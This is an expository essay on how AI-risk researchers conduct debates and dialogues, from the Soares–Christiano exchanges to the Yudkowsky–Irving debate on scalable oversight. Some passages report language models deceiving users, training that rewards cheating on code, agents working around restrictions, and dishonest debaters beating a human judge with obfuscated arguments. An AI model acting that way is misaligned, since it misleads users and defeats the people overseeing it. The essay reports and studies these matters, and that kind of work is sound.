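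Soares had tried unstructured argument, discussion with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none of them noticeably sped up agreement. Christiano was one of the researchers he most admired and had made a serious effort to understand MIRI. If they could not come much closer to agreement, Soares saw little point in spending more hours on people who knew MIRI's views less well. He thought Christiano should probably draw the same conclusion about him.

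Soares recommended that researchers stop trying to convert particular opponents and pursue whatever direction they think is fruitful, provided it doesn't harm other people's work. He still wanted them to write down their beliefs, which clarifies the beliefs and can attract collaborators. He also favoured occasionally arguing with an opponent to expose weak arguments, and thought that small changes of mind might add up. He had held this position since about 2017, before he moderated the 2021 conversations.

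### Whether a better procedure would have worked

One commenter asked how much of Soares's time with Christiano had followed the double crux procedure or involved CFAR's staff. The commenter also asked whether the two had taken breaks of several days, so that either could change his mind in private, and whether a pause would have looked like an admission of defeat. Another suggestion was a kind of insurance in which the winner of a debate compensates the loser. Soares's list of methods includes facilitated discussion but not double crux, so his experience doesn't show that double crux fails.

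Conjecture's format had some of the same weaknesses. Participants had some protection because they could edit or veto the transcript. But they had to find a crux and argue about it in one session of about two hours, and Christiano and Alfour found theirs near the end.

Another commenter was surprised that Soares had spent so few hours, given the importance of the questions. One reply pointed out that his figures excluded time spent by Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers, and that a thousand hours on one opponent would take up much of a year he could spend on alignment. *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution*, an earlier essay by a member of the LessWrong team, argues that deep disagreements commonly take years to resolve. Explaining a view might take only 30 hours, but people rarely spend more than four at a time and often don't return to finish. Even after they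 understand an idea, they may not really believe it until they have seen several examples or until the people around them are willing to discuss it. The essay cites Karnofsky as an example, because his doubts about MIRI changed over the years.

This explanation fits the 15 or 20 hours Soares spent with some people better than the 100 he spent with Christiano. An objection from a commenter on the essay may apply to both cases. The commenter argued that if two people debate for a month and make no progress, either their procedure is broken or one of them is not really trying to resolve the dispute. Soares took part in every conversation he counted, so his figures could reflect his skill at explaining the subject as well as its difficulty. He acknowledged this, but added that he had seen other people attempt the same thing without promising results.

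*Limits to legibility* argues that some of the main cruxes in alignment cannot be fully put into words, because they rest on judgement trained by long experience. It describes someone who suspects that a productivity method would be bad for a particular person, because they have met about a hundred similar people, but who could not convey that suspicion with any list of reasons. A commenter on Soares's post used this idea to explain his experience, and recommended that one person learn both views well enough to compare them. Ngo had made a similar proposal about Yudkowsky's view in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

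### Converting opponents and helping readers

Soares's experience supports the claim that debate rarely converts experienced researchers who have disagreed for years. It is weaker evidence about newcomers or recent disagreements, and one commenter asked whether he had done better with people who had worked in the field for only one to three years. He also relied on memory. Nobody had recorded the participants' opinions before and after the discussions, as some forecasting projects have done, so he could have missed small changes.

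Soares thought published debates were useful to readers, and his evidence does not show otherwise. He wrote that an argument aimed at a person with a very different view won't convince that person "but it might convince bystanders". People regularly told him that he had convinced them of some central claim about AI, but their views had rarely been as far from his as Christiano's, and he could not recall ever having done it on purpose. A commenter knew several newcomers who had learned from the MIRI conversations why researchers disagreed. One of Soares's colleagues thought that publishing those conversations was among the most obviously useful things MIRI had done. This evidence is also anecdotal and comes mostly from people who liked the transcripts enough to discuss them.

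Published disagreement can also put readers off. One commenter argued that machine-learning engineers have good reason to ignore a field that still disputes basic questions and whose theories have produced few distinctive predictions. Another replied that established scientists rarely change their minds in any field. The first commenter answered that alignment was probably worse than other sciences because its standards for good work were uncertain. Alfour had similarly told Christiano that funders could not easily tell good alignment work from bad.

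## The LessWrong dialogues feature

MIRI held its 2021 conversations on Discord, and someone then had to adapt the logs to LessWrong's editor. In 2023 the LessWrong team began building a tool that would let people hold and publish such conversations directly on the site.

### From debates to dialogues

The team announced the tool on 1 April 2023. Ruby (2023) wrote in *New LW Feature: “Debates”* that the success of the MIRI conversations had inspired it. Participants would write directly on LessWrong, either in private or live, and readers could comment on individual replies. As a demonstration, Ruby had two language models, GPT-4 and Claude+, discuss whether debates between AIs could help people supervise AI. Ruby had told Claude+ to defend the method, but within a few exchanges it agreed with GPT-4 that human judges would not be enough. The demonstration later included a sea shanty, a story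 about an AI that turns the world into a pineapple plantation, and a wedding between the two models.

Some readers of *New LW Feature Debates* suspected an April Fools' joke. The demonstration was mostly a joke, but the feature was real. One reader found a working "Subscribe to debate" option in a menu, and the developers were answering bug reports.

More seriously, one reader objected that the word "debate" would split people into camps and make them try to win. A supporter replied that the feature was meant to reduce this. Everyone would agree in advance to take part, and nobody could vote on individual replies, so participants would not be competing for popularity. The supporter liked another reader's suggestion to call it a "dialogue" instead. Someone else proposed assigning sides at random to stop people becoming too attached to them. That might produce better arguments, but it would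 not show readers why researchers hold the views they do.

The team opened the renamed feature to all users in October 2023 with *Announcing Dialogues*, after running about ten dialogues. A user invites one or more people to a shared document, where they can see each other typing and prepare replies at the same time. Edits to a partner's words appear as suggestions that the partner can reject. Habryka advised people to publish after three or four substantial exchanges and add more later, to see whether anyone was interested before spending more time. Readers can subscribe to new replies.

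The designers hoped that writing for a particular person would be easier than writing for everyone. Shah had found the same advantage in private messages, where he had to explain only the steps that his partner disputed. The team also modelled the feature on corridor conversations at conferences. *New LessWrong feature* mentions a retreat organiser who thought these were usually more valuable than the big talks. The team had already filled its own conference venue with small nooks to encourage such conversations, and now wanted to create similar ones in writing that others could read.

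The team also tried to introduce people to each other through a matching page. The page showed each user whose posts they had upvoted most often and how much they had agreed with those people. Users could tick the names of people they wanted to talk to, and the site revealed ticks only when they were mutual. It then prompted each matched pair to suggest topics.

Several users said they would happily talk to almost anyone who had a topic, but had none of their own. One asked why the page started with people instead of topics. Another said they would never contact their top matches, because those people knew so much more that a conversation would only distract them from useful research. Some users feared that the site would leak who was interested in whom. One found it more annoying to hear that an unnamed person wanted to talk than to receive an ordinary message.

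Dialogues also had no way to branch. If one person made four points, the other had to write a very long answer or drop some of them, so one user wanted to split the conversation at such moments. Another pointed out that the branches would need to rejoin, because a single reply often answers several points. Someone also complained that dialogues earned too few upvotes for the effort, but a user who had written several said that each had taken much less time than an ordinary post.

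### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil on when AI will replace remote workers

On 10 November 2023 LessWrong published *AI Timelines*, a dialogue in which Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, tried to find out why their forecasts differed so much. Each first drew a probability distribution for the year when AI could replace people in 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote. The medians were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. They then discussed their differences in writing for about three hours, with Oliver Habryka moderating and summarising.

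Kokotajlo and Cotra both relied on later versions of the model in Cotra's biological anchors report, which treat better algorithms as reducing the computation needed. Erdil thought there was a 50 percent chance that this kind of model captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

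This explains how Erdil could take their model seriously and still arrive at a median three times as long as Cotra's. Suppose her model puts 80 percent of the probability within 40 years and his alternative puts only 20 percent there. Weighted equally, the two give a 50 percent chance within 40 years, so his combined median is 40 years. He also gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175.

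Erdil distrusted arguments for extraordinary conclusions in general. Habryka had also asked when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as now. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, a sceptic calculated that world energy use had never doubled in much less than 20 years. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so reaching it in 20 years would take a doubling every two years. Another commenter replied that the past growth rate came from an economy run by people, and that a million superintelligences might build one that grew much faster. Kokotajlo thought models, and debates between people with different models, were better guides than how strange a conclusion sounded.

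Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how much tedious work (they called it "schlep") it would take to turn an impressive AI into a useful one. Companies could expand training quickly for a few years just by spending more, but after that they would need new chip factories and data centres. Cotra gave about a 25 percent chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers during this period of quick expansion, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. She said the difference between 25 and 50 percent is one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about.

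They also discussed Hofstadter's law, which holds that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law. Kokotajlo accepted it for plans that depend on completing a series of steps. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. But he would not apply Hofstadter's law to a trend, because nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. He thought the scenarios in which AGI took longer relied more on trends, so they needed less correction.

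### A crux they were on the same side of

In his summary, Habryka identified transfer as an important crux. Transfer is the ability to apply what one has learned to a very different situation, as when people whose ancestors hunted on the savannah run companies. Erdil said he would change his forecast substantially if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at its first shooting game within about an hour. That result would also have moved Cotra to a shorter forecast, close to Kokotajlo's.

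Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected transfer to improve greatly in the next few years, so it was not a double crux. They disagreed about what AI could do without it. Cotra compared the AI she expected to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. She thought developers could train an AI so thoroughly in programming and AI research that it would speed up the research while remaining poor at learning unfamiliar things. Erdil expected such gaps to leave AI unable to do some of an engineer's work. Kokotajlo agreed with Cotra's comparison and did not consider transfer a crux for himself.

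Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario and asked how likely each participant would consider AGI by 2027 after each stage. The table gives their answers in percent.

| Stage | Date in scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Late 2023 | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| 1. A better model that can use a mouse and keyboard | Early 2024 | 50 | 28 | 6 |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent | Mid-2024 | 65 | 37 | 12 |
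| 3. A larger model that plays some games well at first try | Early 2025 | 70 | 50 | 15 |
| 4. An assistant that doubles AI researchers' productivity | Mid-2025 | 90 | 75 | 30 |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its company | Early 2026 | 95 | 87 | 95 |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI | Mid-2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Stage 5 multiplies Erdil's odds by about 44, but only roughly doubles those of the other two. Cotra was surprised, because she thought an AI might automate AI research without being able to do everything else. Erdil explained that he had taken the stage to mean an AI that could run nearly the whole laboratory, and that he might hardly change his estimate for one that did only the research. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from different readings of the stage's description.

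The exercise was hurried, and Erdil and Cotra found several stages too vague to score. Kokotajlo repeated it with other people in later years. Participants told him that writing out their own most likely scenario had helped more than the discussion that followed, so he began to focus on the writing.

### How the three forecasts have fared

In early 2025 all three returned to the dialogue in the comments. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. AI had done better than he expected on tests of independent work, but large new models had arrived more slowly. He added that the six stages had been a thought experiment and ran about a year ahead of his real forecast.

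Cotra had shortened her forecast. Around the time of the dialogue, she had commissioned tests of AI agents and expected the tests to remain difficult for two or three years, but AI was on course to master them in half that time. Her view was now close to that of a reviewer who placed himself at the geometric mean of her original position and Kokotajlo's, which would be about seven years based on their original medians. She had also expected agents that could book flights and do simple shopping by then, but these still didn't work well enough for her to use. She said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo if both the test results and the shopping agents had arrived.

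Erdil shortened his median forecast from 40 years to 30, or about 2055. In 2023 he had described a world in which AI might win gold at the mathematical olympiad in about five years, and individual AI companies might earn $30 billion a year in ten years. AI won gold in less than two years. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running above $65 billion a year. These were large errors, but they do not test his main claim, that AI would keep odd weaknesses that stopped it from replacing people in most jobs. He thought progress in handling long tasks was still roughly on trend, so he did not shorten his forecast further.

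A commenter challenged him by citing METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, which had reached 40 minutes and was doubling about every 200 days. At that rate it would reach eight hours in about two years. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The commenter had already noticed a weakness in the measure, since completing half of all day-long tasks is not the same as working as well as a professional.

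Kokotajlo later judged that the world was "roughly at stage 4", a few months behind the scenario. Stage 5 had not arrived by autumn 2026. That September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, whereas in the scenario AI did nearly all of it. The table's percentages for stage 4 can't be used without adjustment, because the delay has left less time before the end of 2027.

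Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil also came up with a more personal test. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had many ideas for AI experiments, and they asked when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need to carry out most of those ideas. Kokotajlo said probably within four years, and Erdil said probably not within fifteen. Each agreed to move towards the other's view depending on what happened in the first four years. AI now writes much of the code at leading companies, which favours Kokotajlo, although only he can say whether it would be enough for most of his ideas. The question was still better than most in these debates because it had a date and the two men expected opposite answers.

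### A set protocol

How widely people used the feature is less clear. The Effective Altruism Forum added it in November 2023 for a week of debates about where to donate, and warned that it might remove the feature if few people used it. On LessWrong, the button for starting a dialogue was first in the main menu, but by March 2024 users had to go to other people's profiles to find it, and it later moved to a separate dialogues page. The format was still in use in 2026, when *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* presented an argument between Davidad and a critic whom commenters called Gabriel.

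Davidad is an AI safety researcher who works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. Gabriel runs projects that try to slow AI progress. They agreed at the start to first state their positions, then question each other to find blind spots, and finally look for concrete cruxes. They aimed to make their disagreements more precise rather than resolve them. When Yudkowsky reread his first log with Ngo, he had wished that both of them had begun by stating their positions.

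Davidad and Gabriel disagreed about whether "good" is a natural abstraction, a concept that different minds would reach independently because it matches a real pattern. Davidad believed it was, and that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models had come to understand the concept itself and no longer merely imitated human values. If so, making AI behave well would be much easier than he had once feared. Gabriel thought that neither people nor AI had discovered any such concept, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations.

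The questions in the second part revealed that Davidad had lost confidence in the idea between 2016 and 2023, and regained it over the past year by talking to language models about it. Gabriel objected that long conversations with anything change what people notice and find convincing, and that people have almost no defence against this. Davidad conceded that he would have avoided language models if he had cared only about keeping his own judgement sound, but he thought the risk worthwhile because somebody had to understand them. An essay setting out his reasons for optimism might well have left out the part these conversations played.

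They also agreed that the models often deceived their users. Davidad blamed the way companies train them to write code, which can reward cheating, and the hostile instructions that many products give them. He believed he could perceive a more truthful tendency beneath the deception. Gabriel saw the deception as a reason not to give the models more power. He would have accepted evidence from putting them in many realistic moral situations and recording what they did, but not the impressions of someone who had spent more than a thousand hours talking to them. Their clearest crux was probably how much such impressions are worth, since Davidad had little other evidence for the change he described.

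In the last part of the dialogue, Davidad looked for evidence that would persuade Gabriel. Gabriel said his crux was that goodness is not a natural abstraction, which was the question they had started with. He then gave examples of progress that would count, such as reliable solutions to coordination problems, or answers to old moral disputes about abortion and prisons that became common knowledge. Davidad predicted that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas would largely dissolve by 2032, though not everyone would know it by then. Gabriel thought it irresponsible to stake humanity's future on a forecast so far removed from present conditions. The conversation ended without combining Davidad's date and Gabriel's examples into a prediction both would accept.

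## Podcasts and live debates

An interviewer has less to defend than the participants in a written dialogue and can ask about whatever a debate left unclear. In March 2022, four months after MIRI began publishing the logs of Richard Ngo's conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Daniel Filan interviewed Ngo on AXRP, Filan's podcast about existential risk from AI. In the episode, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he asked how far Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky and whether their conversation had changed Ngo's mind.

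### What Ngo told an interviewer

Ngo said that he and Yudkowsky agreed much more than readers of their debate might expect. He accepted that something about intelligence was fundamentally dangerous. Even an obedient AI has to choose intermediate steps towards the goal it is given and use whatever helps. Developers want it to reason this way about everything except people, whom it must not manipulate. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was "totally right" that this exception becomes less natural as AI becomes more capable. He saw a similar problem with the size of an AI's goals, because developers want it to generalise in almost every respect but not to turn a small task into a large ambition.

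His main disagreement was about how capable a system must be before this argument applies. He accepted it for highly superintelligent systems but doubted it for systems only somewhat better than people at research. He thought that either he did not understand why Yudkowsky extended it to those weaker systems, or Yudkowsky was trusting an abstraction too much. Readers could piece this position together from the 2021 logs, where it was spread over several days of questions and examples.

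Filan then challenged Ngo's hope that AI would help with safety research before it became dangerous. He pointed out that a good safety researcher has to plan well and understand people, and that these abilities might be enough to make an AI treat people as means to an end. Ngo agreed that this was a reason not to simply tell an AI to solve alignment on its own. He thought people might avoid the danger by understanding AI better or supervising it more closely, and he had seen no proof that either was infeasible. But at the time he could not name a specific proposal that he thought would work.

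Ngo now thought "pivotal act" was a slightly misleading term, because the world might handle the danger through many ordinary measures as it came to understand the scale of the problem. He gave the example of international monitoring of uranium enrichment. But when Filan asked what the debate had changed, Ngo said that explaining his views on governance to Yudkowsky had shown him how much detail they lacked. He had since started a research agenda to work out the plans on which part of his optimism rested.

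Ngo had also changed his mind about how Yudkowsky's beliefs fit together. He, Shah and others had tried hard to find a precise argument about AGI in Yudkowsky's writing on utility functions, and had basically failed. Ngo now thought that no such argument was possible with present theory. He believed Yudkowsky used utility functions to point towards a future theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky could not yet state, and that Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism and self-improvement came from the same intuitions. If so, Yudkowsky's conclusion will survive when critics refute his arguments one at a time, and he cannot fully show other people why they should believe it.

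Ngo criticised some of MIRI's work on ideal reasoners, comparing it to designing a train by considering what happens as it approaches the speed of light. But he thought many machine-learning researchers made the opposite mistake, blocking the most obvious route by which training could produce a harmful goal while leaving others open. One of his examples was CIRL, the method Shah had discussed with Yudkowsky, in which an AI is uncertain about what people want. Ngo said that uncertainty does not by itself direct an AI towards human preferences. He thought a good model of how people choose their actions might do so, but the models he had seen were too simple.

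In response to Filan's questions, Ngo also attributed about half of his worry about advanced AI to alignment, a quarter to failures of governance related to alignment, and a quarter to misuse or to conflicts that new technology might cause. He expected AI to outperform people first on tasks lasting minutes, then hours, then days, and thought each tenfold increase in length would be about as hard as the one before. METR's later measurements of task length roughly fit this expectation.

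### A vote on existential risk

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in June 2023 on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About two thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules reward the team that gains votes, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

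Audience votes taken before and after a debate are weak evidence of what people learned. Support falls by three points whether 3% of listeners abandon the motion and nobody adopts it, or 23% abandon it and 20% adopt it. The votes also do not record which arguments persuaded people.

The motion also combined several questions. LeCun argued that engineers could give future AI objectives and guardrails that would keep it under human control. Someone could agree and still vote for the motion because they thought that nobody had yet built such objectives or that careless developers might leave them out. To find where they disagreed, the speakers would have had to ask whether LeCun's method would work and whether everyone who could build dangerous AI would use it.

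A reader later posted a list of cruxes that the speakers had not reached. One commenter thought the post captured what was frustrating about both this event and much of the public argument over AI risk. Another, who could not bear to watch the debate, said that many conversations turn into debates without anyone planning it, and that looking for cruxes might turn them back into conversations.

### Shapira's search for a crux

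Shapira, who shares most of Yudkowsky's views, invites critics to debate him and tries to find the premise on which they first disagree. *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* reissues an October 2023 debate with Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who was then a PhD student at Oregon State University. Pope said that alignment had probably been "basically solved" for a couple of years. He credited training models to imitate people, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly.

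Pope compared alignment to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would perform badly in a modern high-performance car, but engineers know how to improve suspension as cars get faster. Similarly, he did not mean that the methods of 2023 would control any future AI. He thought alignment methods had kept up with AI so far, and he saw no reason to expect AI's abilities to jump so far ahead that all of these methods would fail.

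His deeper argument was that an AI becomes good at something only if its training data show the difference between doing it well and doing it badly. To write moving poetry, for example, it needs examples that somebody has judged, or a chance to see which poems make people cry. People can at least partly understand such judgements, so they should be able to guide the AI in any field where it becomes capable.

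Shapira replied that people will eventually be unable to judge what an AI offers them. He imagined a model that proposes a DNA sequence for people to approve. The resulting organism seems harmless, but two days later everyone dies. Pope asked what data had made the model so good at biology. This is a serious question, but the danger remains because an AI can also learn from experiments and automatic tests. A test might show that a sequence does what its designer intended without showing people what else it does.

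Shapira and Pope also disagreed about what human history implies for AI. Humans reached the Moon even though no species had trained for space travel, and Shapira expected AI to go beyond its training in a similar way. Pope attributed the human case to accumulated knowledge, since people pass on their discoveries while most of what a beaver learns is lost when it dies. He would expect progress to speed up greatly in any species that began passing on its knowledge, but he did not think this implied a similar leap for AI.

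Pope agreed that an AI would be frightening if it searched through plans for the real world the way a chess program searches through moves. A chess program considers huge numbers of moves and picks the one that scores highest, and an AI that chose plans this way would find and exploit any flaw in the scoring. He thought AI was moving away from this design and towards imitating behaviour that had worked before. He counted MuZero as an example of such imitation, because its training makes it more likely to repeat moves from games that went well.

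Shapira speaks of a "doom train" that critics get off at different stops, and his series of questions helps identify the key points on which each critic disagrees with him. The table shows where he and Pope disagreed.

| Claim | Shapira | Pope |
|---|---|---|
| A program could turn any goal into superhuman actions | Yes | Yes |
| Such a program could run in a present data centre | Yes | Probably |
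| AI development is likely to lead to one | Yes | No, it would be very hard to reach |
| It would be far more capable than the alternatives | Yes | Probably not |
| AI that reasons far beyond its training data would probably be disastrous | Yes | No, the data would still shape its aims |

The point in the last row came up almost by accident. Pope and Shapira had been arguing for most of an hour about how far reasoning can take an AI beyond its data when Pope asked whether the answer made much difference to the chance of doom. He thought an AI that generalised better would also generalise better from its alignment training, so the question was a crux for Shapira but not for him. Shapira then asked Pope to assume that a general goal-pursuing optimiser existed and explain how to align it, but Pope found the assumption too vague to reason about.

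Under questioning, Pope clarified his position. He said current methods would probably not work perfectly on the superintelligences people were likely to build, but would work well enough to prevent human extinction, which is a much weaker claim than "solved" suggests. He put his probability of doom at 4 percent, and Shapira put his at about 50 percent by 2040. In closing, Shapira said he was least convinced by Pope's account of how humans had reached the Moon. Pope agreed that this part of his case was relatively weak and that it was still somewhat mysterious how far logical reasoning can extend beyond training data.

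Shapira said he had changed his mind slightly because Pope had made survival easier to imagine. Pope had warned at the start that he did not expect to change his own mind, because he had already read Yudkowsky's exchanges with Ngo and some of those with Christiano. Reading those published logs beforehand saved time, but it left Shapira with few arguments that were new to Pope.

Some of Pope's forecasts have held up well. He expected AI in 2028 to be fast, cheap and able to program expertly in every language, and by 2026 AI was writing much of the code at leading companies. His optimism about alignment looks less secure, because some agents have worked around restrictions. He and Ngo could both reply that the agents' training had rewarded this, but that would mean developers do not always train agents to behave as they want.

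Shapira debated Hanson in July 2024. Hanson put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent, while Shapira again said about 50 percent. Their odds differ by a factor of roughly 100 or more. A single crux could explain that gap only if settling it would leave one of them almost certain.

Hanson's 2008 argument rested on rivals copying improvements, not on a limit to how intelligent a machine can become. In his debate with Pope, Shapira said that some people saw no evidence that anything could be much smarter than an individual human, and that he thought Hanson was one of them. Proving that much smarter minds are possible would not have refuted Hanson's argument. Shapira would also have had to show that one AI could keep its advantage, or that many competing AIs would be just as deadly.

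### Alexander and Pinker choose letters

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker had called most stories of AI doom preposterous. Six days later he declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), calling formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thought they reduce a complicated subject to two sides, reward clever put-downs, and turn the argument into a contest for dominance, and that the vote depends on who is in the audience. He shared Alexander's respect for bets but thought people should bet on predictions they can check, not on how many listeners they persuade.

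Pinker had taken part in only one such contest, a Munk Debate about human progress. One of his opponents, the writer Malcolm Gladwell, opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he did not think anyone had found the event edifying.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that debates in person are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and would have enjoyed reading it aloud on stage while Pinker tried to defend it. This purpose has some merit, since an author can ignore a critical essay more easily than a person standing opposite. But its aim is to hold someone to account, and an embarrassed speaker has little reason to admit a mistake.

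Writing also let Alexander look up and quote Pinker's earlier statements. He argued that Pinker had doubted further progress at each stage since 2019. In 2022, for example, they had discussed whether larger models would still fail at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that they would, and GPT-4 then did such sums easily. In a live debate, the audience would have had to trust Alexander's memory or wait while he found the quotations.

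According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report about Pinker's first letter, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

Alexander and Pinker disagreed more about what intelligence is. Pinker said any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He added that mental abilities tend to rise together in people and other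 animals, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

That pattern supports Alexander's claim that general ability is a useful idea, but it doesn't settle whether AI will exceed its training as Shapira feared. Newer models learn from more data on almost every subject, so Pope could also expect their abilities to rise together. Pinker's separate point about experiments concerns how quickly a very intelligent system could learn facts that nobody has yet discovered.

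Nobody could question the writers while they were writing their letters. Pinker (2026) replied to Alexander's letter almost seven weeks later, on 23 November, with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that takes about 52 minutes to read. He repeated that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. He also observed that Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three without giving a date, which an interviewer could have asked for straight away.

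The written debate between Alexander and Pinker was still partly a performance. Both joked about duels, and Pinker took the heading of his essay's first part from the words Alexander had imagined saying to him on stage. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in the novelist's voice, awarded them points. The fictional Rand thought the two agreed that AI was dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it, and differed only about the nature of the machine.

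Pinker's objections apply mainly to contests with a winner. Ngo's conversation with Filan was also live, but Ngo lost nothing by saying that he agreed with Yudkowsky or that his own plans lacked detail. Shapira's debate with Pope was more adversarial, but Pope was able to interrupt and point out that they might be arguing about something that did not matter to his conclusion. An essayist who makes the same mistake may not hear about it until the essay is finished. Two speakers can also look for their disagreements before they argue, as Yudkowsky and Irving did in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they proposed to take turns stating beliefs while the other man used the height of his hand to show how strongly he disagreed.

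## Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight, August 2026

Yudkowsky and Irving debated for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment research. Irving had left the UK AI Security Institute to become chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded to work on aligning superintelligence. According to the transcript that gustaf published in November, Yudkowsky opened by proposing to resolve all their disagreements within the hour, and the audience laughed. Soares had spent about a hundred hours on his disagreements with Christiano. Yudkowsky and Irving first surveyed their disagreements and how Resolution might help, then discussed scalable oversight in depth.

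### A survey by hand height

Yudkowsky wanted to quickly survey his disagreements with Irving, shown by the height of a hand, before they argued about any one belief. In his first conversation with Ngo, he had gone straight to the point he suspected Ngo was stuck on, and he later regretted how that looked.

Yudkowsky began by saying he believed current human institutions "or their close neighbors" could not align superintelligence. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

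The belief combines a claim about how hard the problem is with a claim about how competent institutions are. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he does not think the problem is insoluble in principle. He also ruled out institutions slightly better than today's by including close neighbours. A listener might raise a hand because the problem looks easier than Yudkowsky believes or because a new institution looks more capable, and the raised hand does not show which. Krakovna had met a similar difficulty when her DeepMind colleagues gave each of Yudkowsky's 2022 claims a single score.

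Irving does not seem to think that alignment is easy. In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a podcast about AI, he said the right time to slow down had already passed. He thought it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough. MIRI also wants AI development to stop, so Irving could disagree strongly with Yudkowsky about what institutions can achieve and still largely agree with him about what they should do now.

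### Two AIs before a human judge

Scalable oversight is meant to help people give feedback on AI work they cannot judge alone. The recorded talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of asking an AI for a big report on public policy or scientific experiments. People who do not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, so they cannot reward the AI for making it correct. They need help from an AI to judge it.

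Irving's best-known proposal for providing that help is debate, which he put forward with Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, in *AI Safety via Debate*. Another talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a version in which a human judge chooses between two answers to a question. A different AI argues for each answer, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The hope is that the honest AI wins, because a liar has to defend a false statement somewhere and its opponent can point to it.

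Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a 300-page report proves that an old bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, but she has no time to redo the calculations. One AI argues that the bridge is safe, and another argues that it is not. The second AI points out that the conclusion depends on the strength of the main beams, which depends on the grade of steel, and that the report assumes the wrong grade. If the first AI denies this, the engineer can settle the question by looking up the grade in the bridge's records.

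The same approach could work for much longer arguments. A claim might depend on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on down to statements simple enough for a person to check. If one simple statement is false, an honest critic can lead the judge to it by picking the faulty claim at each level. The last column of the table shows how often the critic succeeds if it picks correctly nine times in ten.

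| Simple statements in the argument | Choices the critic makes | Chance of reaching the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 53% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 9 | 39% |

The judge checks only one statement in each debate, which is the main reason to think people could use debate to supervise AI far more capable than themselves. But the critic has to be very reliable over many exchanges. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when current models reason back and forth against each other, their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. He concluded that experiments so far do not show how debate between superintelligent systems would go.

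### When nobody can find the flaw

The table also holds only if the critic can recognise the false statement. Irving had learned from experiments with people that critics sometimes can't. He hired Beth Barnes to work at OpenAI, where she had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. She found several weaknesses in the rules and fixed all but the last, which was that a dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a mistake neither debater could locate. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

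In the example with a thousand statements, a critic who knows that something is wrong but not where has one chance in a thousand of guessing the false statement. If the guess is wrong, the judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted. Telling the judge to reject every argument that a critic calls suspicious would not help, because a critic can also call a long, correct argument suspicious.

Debate can fail because of limits in the debaters' abilities as well as their honesty. Irving described future models as superintelligent but "not magic", and expected them to be able to explain only part of why something is true. If they are better at finding evidence for a false claim than at finding evidence that refutes it, the false claim can win. In June 2025 Irving posted a new form of debate, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but a year later he said that researchers still had no good solution to obfuscated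 arguments.

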